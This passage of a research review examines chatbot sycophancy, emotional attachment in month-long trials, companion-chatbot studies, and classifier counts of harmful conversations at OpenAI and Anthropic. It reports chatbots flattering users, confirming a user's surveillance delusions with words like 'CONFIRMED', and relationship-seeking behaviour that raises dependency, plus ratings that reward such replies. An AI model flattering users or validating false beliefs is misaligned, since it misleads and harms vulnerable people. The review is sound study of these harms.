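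The main contrary result comes from economics. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. If flattery entrenches people's initial leanings, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to a chatbot.

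The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It still narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. The chatbot also slightly improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations were supportive and the gap barely narrowed, although it was no wider than among people who had no chatbot.

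So flattery did harm here, but only by cancelling the benefit of useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. The results of Cheng and colleagues are compatible with this, because a chatbot has much less to contribute to a private quarrel. Even a slanted summary of the tax rules contains facts that may be new to the user and can change their mind. But a chatbot's only information about a quarrel is what the user has told it, so a slanted reading mostly repeats the user's story. Advice about personal conflicts is therefore a better place to look for harm from sycophancy than advice in general.

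### What a preference test rewards

In the live-chat experiment, people rated the flattering model's replies higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company running the same comparison as a product test would have chosen the flattering model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, and that market forces alone are unlikely to fix it.

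More recent evidence supports part of this argument. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. They found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others, even though it was correct 81.9% of the time under repeated challenge, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most flattering version. But they didn't rate either flattering version significantly higher than the default. The study also found no differences in writing quality or changes of opinion. Because its 398 participants were spread over two tasks and four versions, it could have missed moderate differences in any of these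 measures.

Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that Hall and Hart found a similar pattern when 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more but felt they learned more from the challenging one. They responded to an ordinary chatbot much as they did to the validating one.

Users may thus already be getting about as much flattery as they want. If so, preference tests are more likely to stop companies from removing existing flattery than to push them to add more. The April update is a partial counterexample, since users preferred it to a less flattering model, but the two models also differed in other ways.

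A company that tests a more candid model should expect lower user ratings and should not treat them as proof that the model is worse. Recruiting more users would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. Adding questions about trust, quality or fairness would not help either, because flattery raises all of these ratings, so the company can't use one to detect the bias in another.

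The test should measure an outcome that doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot. A company could use disputes on which independent judges have agreed, including some in which the user is right, and measure whether people end up closer to the judges' verdict. For real conflicts, it could ask users a few weeks later whether they had spoken to the other person and how it went, and ask the other person too where possible. Preference ratings would still be useful for comparing models that do equally well on these measures. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, for instance, users preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by a wider margin than they preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one.

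## Two month-long trials of emotional attachment to chatbots

Most of the sycophancy experiments lasted a single session, but someone who turns to a chatbot for company may talk to it every day for months. Two randomised trials followed people for four weeks. In the first, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the version of ChatGPT that people used made no detectable difference to their loneliness or their dependence on the chatbot. The second was by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. People who used a friendly chatbot gradually found it less engaging, but they were sadder when conversations ended than people who used a more formal one. A friendlier chatbot did not leave people detectably better off in either trial.

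### Nine ways to use ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups of about 109 people. One personal prompt was a request for help reflecting on what the user was grateful for, while a non-personal one was an invitation to discuss remote work and productivity. Participants reported how lonely they felt, how much they socialised with real people, how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot and whether their use had become a problem.

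The October 2025 revision of the paper reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect, although people and chatbots talked differently across conditions.

The first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, appeared in March 2025 and reported more than the revision did. Its abstract, as quoted by Nolan (2025) in *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, described voice chatbots as apparently better than text for loneliness and dependence, though this advantage shrank at high levels of use. A joint statement by the two teams, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), added that non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence". Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* reported that discussing personal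 topics tended to lead to loneliness in the short term. Readers had good reason to take such claims as causal, because the voices and topics were randomly assigned, but the revised paper no longer supports them.

The earlier pattern was always weak evidence. Comparing each voice with text, and two of the conversation types with the third, on four outcomes takes 16 tests, so one or more "significant" results could easily have arisen by chance. The claim that voice helped light users more than heavy users was also weak because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, rather than being randomly assigned to light or heavy use.

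Although the result was not significant, voice and topic may still have effects that were too small or too variable for this trial to detect. The trial also compared versions of ChatGPT only with each other, with no group that went without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether people who use ChatGPT end up lonelier than they would have been without it.

### Why heavy users can be lonelier without the chatbot causing it

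Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This finding survived the revision, and it was also the one that made headlines. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT* lists Vice's "People Who Use ChatGPT Too Much Are Becoming Emotionally Addicted to It". Yet the joint statement had described the link between extended use and worse outcomes as a correlation that was "not causal". At least one article, MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier*, warned that lonely people might be more likely to seek out the chatbot.

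The trial did not randomly assign how long people chatted, and randomisation only supports causal conclusions about differences between the randomly assigned groups. The finding is easy to misread as causal because it comes from a randomised trial.

Imagine that 1,000 people use a chatbot that has no effect on loneliness. During the month, 200 of them go through something painful, such as a break-up. Half of these 200 become heavy users, compared with one in eight of the other 800, which makes 100 heavy users from each group. Suppose 60% of the people who had a painful month are lonely at the end of it, compared with 20% of the rest. Then 80 of the 200 heavy users are lonely, or 40%, compared with 200 of the 800 light users, or 25%. That is an odds ratio of 2, the same as for the debt chatbot, even though this chatbot doesn't affect loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the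 start would not remove the gap, because the painful events came later.

There is good evidence that people in difficulty seek out chatbots. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* describes a survey in which 18% of college students had used AI for their mental health, and those with more severe symptoms were more likely to have done so. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* describes a study that surveyed the same people every four months. Those who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next, and those who increased their social use tended to feel more isolated afterwards. Isolation and social use of chatbots may therefore each increase the other.

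Longer studies have similar findings but are not conclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, twice about a year apart. Using the characters for companionship predicted lower wellbeing later, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. However, only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and statistical corrections cannot fully make up for the missing answers. Repeated surveys show which change came first, but they cannot rule out that a third factor caused both.

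A daily limit would help if heavy use causes loneliness, but if loneliness causes heavy use, the limit might take away something harmless or even comforting. To find out which is true, a company could remind a random half of its users to take breaks, then compare loneliness in the two halves, including users who ignored the reminders. Until someone runs that test, the correlation is still useful for deciding where to look for people who are struggling, because heavy users are more likely to be among them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), the companion analysis of ChatGPT usage records, found emotional conversations concentrated in a small group of heavy users.

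### Setting the dose of friendliness

The second trial manipulated the chatbot's behaviour much more precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences of its own, shares more about "itself" over time and acts as though it is invested in the user.

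To control the strength of this behaviour, they used a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the later layers use to choose the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector the researchers add. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 0.5 they add half the vector, at 1 they add all of it, and at −1 they subtract it.

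To find the vector, the team built about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They did not change the model itself, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

Instructing a chatbot to be "fairly friendly" would be simpler than using a steering vector, but users can undo such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner midway through a conversation, models with only written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models with a strong steering vector moved by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study with 297 people, stronger steering steadily increased relationship-seeking behaviour,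 with little loss of coherence.

The main trial randomly assigned participants to one of five settings, from −1 (coldest) to 1 (friendliest), with about 400 people at each. Plotting the average outcome at each setting gives a dose-response curve, as in a drug trial where different groups take different amounts. The curve shows whether the effect keeps growing as the dose increases. Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the chatbot's displays of emotion and claims about its life may have seemed excessive. A trial that compared only the two extremes would have missed this peak.

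Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 commercial and open models from 2023 to 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at about 0.28. If that is right, making a typical 2025 chatbot somewhat friendlier would have increased attachment, though going further would have started to put people off. The placement is rough because it relies on another language model's scores for single replies to 100 prompts.

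The dial changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. On standard tests, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Participants may have been responding partly to flattery, and a chatbot that joked and shared stories without flattering anyone might have had different effects.

### Liking and wanting

The trial began with 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

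The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot (a positive setting) with those who used a relationship-avoiding one (a negative setting). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How likeable it was, average over the month | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
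| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but some gamblers, for example, feel a stronger urge to place the next bet while enjoying it less. In this trial, the researchers measured liking with daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which they call separation distress.

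Participants liked the relationship-seeking chatbots less as the month went on, but their separation distress rose. The six points in the table are the average gap in distress between the two kinds of chatbot. Distress also rose by about two points a week across all participants, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Much of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of a pleasant, paid routine.

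Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down and letting them either leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% said goodbye, compared with roughly 28% of people in a separate study who had had only one session. The paper describes the first group as "twice as likely" to say goodbye, but that figure is an odds ratio. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so the groups may also have differed in other ways. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a relationship-seeking chatbot than to a relationship-avoiding one, partly because many said goodbye even to the coldest version. The behavioural evidence is therefore weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

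For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one additional person would show it for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. These figures are useful for comparing versions, but they are not estimates of the share of users who are addicted. The classification depends only on whether each person's estimated trends went up or down, so someone whose enjoyment fell by a point while their sadness rose by a point would count as showing the pattern.

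Falling excitement and growing attachment are also normal in friendships and marriages, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. They think the chatbot pattern is different because participants felt less and less understood as the weeks went by and their health didn't improve. That is reasonable, but the changes were small. Participants rated the friendly chatbots only about three points less engaging by the end of the month. The trial is fairly good evidence that pleasure and attachment can move in different directions, but much weaker evidence of anything resembling addiction.

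### Better mood, but no better health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. Relationship-seeking chatbots had no discernible effect on emotional or social health compared with relationship-avoiding ones. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from -0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect.

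People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly chatbot, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was about the same and the political group was better off. This suggests that the two groups differed more because emotional conversations failed to help than because they did harm, although the comparison with the single-session group was not randomized either.

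Participants could tell when the chatbot remembered them, but being remembered made no detectable difference to their health or to how much they liked the chatbot.

These results apply to ordinary adults whom researchers paid to have short conversations. They may not hold for a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours at night. An average over 2,000 people would also hardly change if two or three of them became seriously unwell. Llama 3.1 was less capable than the leading models of 2025, and far less capable than today's. A model that converses better might hold people's interest for longer, or help them more. Nobody in the main trial went without a chatbot, so the precise estimates compare friendly chatbots with formal ones and don't show how either compares with an evening spent with other people.

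### What a first session overstates

The most useful result for companies that build chatbots is that the gap in engagement ratings between the friendly and formal chatbots narrowed by about 0.36 points per session. Slightly less than half of this came from people tiring of the friendly chatbots, and the rest came from people warming to the formal ones. A company that collects ratings after a first conversation, as developers commonly do when gathering training data, would overestimate the lasting advantage of friendliness almost threefold.

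That error can change a decision. Suppose a friendlier model is 11 points more engaging in the first session but 6 points less accurate, and the company weights the two equally. The friendlier model wins by 5 points on first-session ratings but loses by 2 on ratings from the twentieth session, when its engagement lead has shrunk to 4.

Longer tests would not be enough, because the friendly chatbots were still 4 points ahead after twenty sessions. A company that cared only about engagement would have chosen them in a short test or a long one. Counting return visits, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update, could make matters worse, because people return to a product when they like it or when they want it, and the count can't separate the two. (The trial can't show how often people would have come back by choice, since it paid them for completing each week.) Asking people about helpfulness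 and measuring their wellbeing after several weeks is more informative. The friendly chatbots had no advantage on those measures, so a company could make its model more formal without making it less useful.

The results also suggest that some of the people who called GPT-5 cold in its first days in August 2025 might have minded less by September, if people warm to a more formal chatbot over a few weeks. But the trial's participants may have adjusted more easily because they hadn't recently lost a chatbot they were attached to. A company facing such complaints could keep the old model available for a month and ask the same users again before deciding whether to change the new one.

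### Trials that compared chatbots with something else

Other trials have included people who didn't talk to a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but only 155 people completed the study, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

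People who thought of Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to report that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no higher on an established questionnaire about their social lives. If Replika's makers surveyed these users about its benefits, they would get a flattering answer that the broader measure didn't support. The trial also provides some evidence that companion chatbots are not unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were found to have been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

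In a trial of 296 first-semester students, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, and chatting with Sam improved students' mood more than journaling, but it didn't reduce their loneliness any more than journaling did. As in the Oxford trial, a better mood after each conversation did not lead to a lasting improvement. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people also need the chance to support someone else, which a chatbot can't give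 them.

The clearest report of reduced loneliness comes from a trial of Flourish, an app with a different purpose. Its chatbot suggests activities, including some that involve other people, such as paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to either the app or a waiting list. Over six weeks both groups became less lonely, and the group with the app improved slightly more. Students with the app also reported more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging, but there was no significant change in depression, anxiety or stress.

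There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Two of the trial's authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and another holds shares in it. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can make almost any activity look helpful by comparison. The extra fall in loneliness was very small and only just statistically significant, and none of the trial's main effects would pass the stricter 0.5% threshold for new causal claims. Still, a chatbot that encourages people to connect with each other could plausibly reduce loneliness more than one that offers itself as a friend. A trial could test this by giving one group Flourish and another the same chatbot without the social activities.

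Researchers have made larger claims for chatbots built for treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements in symptoms in a trial of Therabot with 106 people who had depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Baranwal's *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (2026) describes a 12-week trial in Israel in which university students' anxiety and depression improved modestly. These trials tested treatment for people with symptoms, so they are poor evidence that a general-purpose chatbot makes a healthy companion. They do show that an average benefit is possible, and that a safety rule against all emotional conversation with AI would prevent such benefits.

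Researchers know much less about the people who might gain most from an artificial companion. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the study on texting strangers, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might help isolated older adults more. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found three randomised trials that measured loneliness in this age group, with 190 participants in total. Their combined estimate favours the AI systems, but the confidence interval ranges from a very large benefit to a large harm.

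## What conversation records show about rare harms

Companies that run chatbots can find thousands of cases of a harm that is too rare to study in a trial, but only if they look for them. In early 2025, when disturbing conversations with ChatGPT were spreading, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so the company did not see the scale of the problem.

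OpenAI and Anthropic have since published counts of troubling conversations. These are the best public evidence of how often chatbots may feed delusions or replace a user's own judgement, but they depend heavily on the software that does the counting.

### Classifying chats that nobody reads

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. To sort conversations, companies give a language model each conversation and a written question, such as whether the user expresses affection for the chatbot, and the model outputs yes, no or unsure. If the company keeps only these outputs, no employee has to see the conversation.

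Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 of these classifiers in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Five broad ones checked each conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 looked for details, such as the chatbot calling the user "honey", and ran only if a related broad classifier had flagged the conversation. This saved a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content.

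Anthropic's tool, Clio, produces summaries as well as labels, because labels alone do not show what people and chatbots are doing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied it to about 1.5 million randomly chosen Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small, cheap model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated how serious each remaining conversation was and described what had happened in it. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations. The researchers read the group summaries and found that they were not always faithful to the underlying chats.

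### Distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues looked for "disempowerment". They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

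| Type of potential | Definition | Example of a severe case | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
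| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values | The user outsources many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up roughly 40% of use. Because rates differ this much by topic, the overall rate can fall when more programmers sign up, even if the advice on relationships doesn't improve.

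In one group of severe cases, users took technical glitches and coincidences as signs that someone was watching them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". This kind of validation led to reality distortion more often than invented facts did, and users usually sought it. In cases of action distortion, Claude often wrote entire messages to romantic partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged.

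Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harms had occurred, such as a user saying they had ended a relationship because of a false belief, or regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). They consider these figures a likely lower bound, since people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot. But the classifiers may also have flagged conversations where no such harm occurred, and the team had only a handful of confirmed examples to check them against.

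### How accurate the labels are

The team checked the main ratings more thoroughly. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for distortion and four for conditions that might make it more likely, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. Across these 350 ratings, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level (none, mild, moderate or severe) as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

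The second figure offers limited reassurance because it counts a moderate case labelled "severe" as a success, and that mistake matters most for the published rates. Moderate action distortion potential occurred in about 1 in 113 conversations, about 50 times as often as the severe kind. If the model mislabelled just 2% of moderate cases as severe, those errors alone would account for the entire severe rate of 1 in 6,000. A check on 50 conversations cannot rule that out. With only one human rater, it also cannot show how often two people would have agreed.

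Rare problems are hard to count even with a classifier that seems accurate. Suppose 1 in 1,300 conversations is a severe case, and a classifier catches 95% of severe cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will correctly flag 731 of the 769 severe cases, but it will also flag 9,992 other conversations, so only about 7% of its 10,723 flags will be correct. The table shows how much this percentage depends on the rate of false alarms.

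| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Rate the company would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,992 | 7% | 1 in 93 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 42% | 1 in 578 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 88% | 1 in 1,203 |

Anthropic's system must have a lower false-alarm rate than the 1% in the first row, which would have produced a reported rate of about 1 in 100 or higher. The reported rate was 1 in 1,300, so the system wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 1,300 harmless conversations. Even with a false-alarm rate that low, half of its flags could be wrong.

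Screening out technical chats probably reduced false alarms, because the main classifier processed only about 7% of the conversations, though Sharma and colleagues did not measure this effect. But in their test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model also discarded about 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

The best way to correct the count is to have people read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations. If readers confirm only 60 of 100 flags, for example, 40% of the count is false alarms. But reading chats without users' consent would break the promise that nobody reads them. Claude users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down share the conversation with Anthropic, and the team drew its test conversations from those. People who rate chats may differ from those who don't, so the classifier may work less well on unrated chats.

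How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what it does with a flag. If it only shows a helpline number, a classifier whose flags are right 7% of the time may be good enough, because an unnecessary helpline number does little harm. The same classifier would be far too inaccurate to justify suspending accounts or calling the police.

### Users liked many of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. A company that trained a model on such ratings, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update, could therefore reward the behaviour it wanted to reduce.

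Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's output or adopted its value judgements. The signs the classifiers looked for often included regret, and users who write that they regret following advice are less likely to click thumbs-up, so the low ratings may not mean that people recognise bad advice once they have tried it. The result for value judgements is especially weak because the team never found a confirmed example to test that classifier on.

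Reality distortion was the exception, because users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations above average. Most showed no regret, and some had confronted supposed conspirators or ended relationships. A company that relies on complaints will probably miss these cases, such as a user who now believes their family is spying on them, even though it will hear from users who regret sending a text message.

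These comparisons do not show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The team also tested a preference model, the kind that stands in for human raters during training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so this model did not show the apparent bias of the thumbs data, but it did not correct the problem either.

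The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. This rise doesn't show that the new models were worse. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are troubling and 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model prevents 300 of those complaints, the troubling share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of troubling conversations stays the same. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

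### ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

OpenAI's usage analysis covered just over 3 million conversations, not the 40 million sometimes claimed. The joint statement by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", but Phang and colleagues report about 36 million classifications, with several classifiers applied to each conversation.

One study compared a random group of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. Emotional language was more common among the power users. Of about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most rarely or never triggered a typical classifier for emotional language, but the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

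The team also surveyed 4,076 users and found only small differences between the two groups. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most people in both groups did not. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also used more affectionate language and sought more support from it, which is some evidence that the classifiers measure what they are meant to. However, the survey was an optional pop-up on the website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many of the people the study was about.

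This research project studied emotional language and did not estimate how many users were in danger. OpenAI published such estimates in October 2025.

### From 0.07% to 560,000 people

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

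Raicu cites 800 million weekly users in a commentary on the estimates. At that scale, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. A problem that affects this many people deserves a dedicated safety team, even if the percentage is small.

But 560,000 is the number of people whose messages a classifier would flag, and some flags will be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It does not give the error rates others would need to correct the figure.

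The weekly figure also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a year. If the same people show signs every week, the yearly share is also 0.07% of users. If the signs appear in entirely different people each week, it could be as high as 3.6%. We also can't compare 0.07% of users with Anthropic's 1 in 1,300 conversations, although the two numbers are almost equal, because someone who has 20 conversations a week has 20 chances to be counted in a weekly share of users.

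### The release tests that followed

OpenAI had long tested new models on suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, it added tests for emotional reliance and for other mental health emergencies to its standard safety testing of future releases. A language model grades the tested model's replies against OpenAI's policies. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it confirmed that both new tests were now part of its safety review before deployment.

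The October update to GPT-5 raised the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards from 27% to 92% in conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions, and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. These results come from deliberately hard cases. For ordinary use, OpenAI estimated from real traffic that inadequate replies had become 65% to 80% less common.

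All these figures measure the chatbot's replies, whereas the 0.07% is a share of its users. If people are already unwell when they open ChatGPT, that share would stay the same even if every reply were perfect. Fewer bad replies would be good news, but they would not show that fewer people are having delusions or that those who do are recovering sooner.

Later figures also cover ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In multi-conversation tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. The post does not give starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many unsafe replies remain. It also gives no new estimate of how many users are in distress, and the October 2025 figures appear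 to be the latest.

GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly worse than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance, but the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI also checked the model's replies during online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable ones. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. This is an improvement on the A/B tests of April 2025, for which OpenAI listed only approval signals, but the company has not said how large a drop on the new tests would stop a release.

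### What the records leave out

None of these counts shows that a chatbot caused anyone's distress. Phang and colleagues tracked their power users over time and found that most changed little, while some became more emotional in their conversations and others less so. They could not tell whether the model or something in the users' lives caused these changes. A company could learn more by randomly varying the chatbot's behaviour, but the researchers argue that people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. Partly for that reason, they ran a separate trial with MIT.

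Judging whether ChatGPT makes psychosis more common also requires a baseline, the share of similar people who would show signs of psychosis in a typical week without it. If that share is also 0.07%, ChatGPT may just be where people reveal an illness they already have. If it is 0.02%, ChatGPT either attracts people who are unwell or makes them worse. General population surveys cannot easily supply this number because they use interviews and diagnoses rather than a classifier's reading of chat messages, and because ChatGPT's users differ from the general population in age and other ways.

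Medical records contain some information that chat records lack. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In 28 cases, or 0.013%, the notes described chatbot use that had made psychosis worse. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and had set off new ones in 3. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, so clinicians may want to ask about chatbot use when someone first develops psychosis.

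Bergson and colleagues measure something different from OpenAI, although they write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's. Their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, and it misses everyone whose clinician did not ask about chatbots or did not write down the answer. They also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but stress that this cannot establish cause. That period was about 57% of the time they studied, and chatbots were becoming much more popular, so most cases would probably have fallen within it anyway. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, likewise concludes that the reported cases cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

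Uncertainty about cause is a poor reason to delay simple precautions. After OpenAI's joint research with MIT linked heavy use to worse outcomes, safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months. Their doubts about the evidence were reasonable, but a reminder is a small burden and a company can easily remove it.

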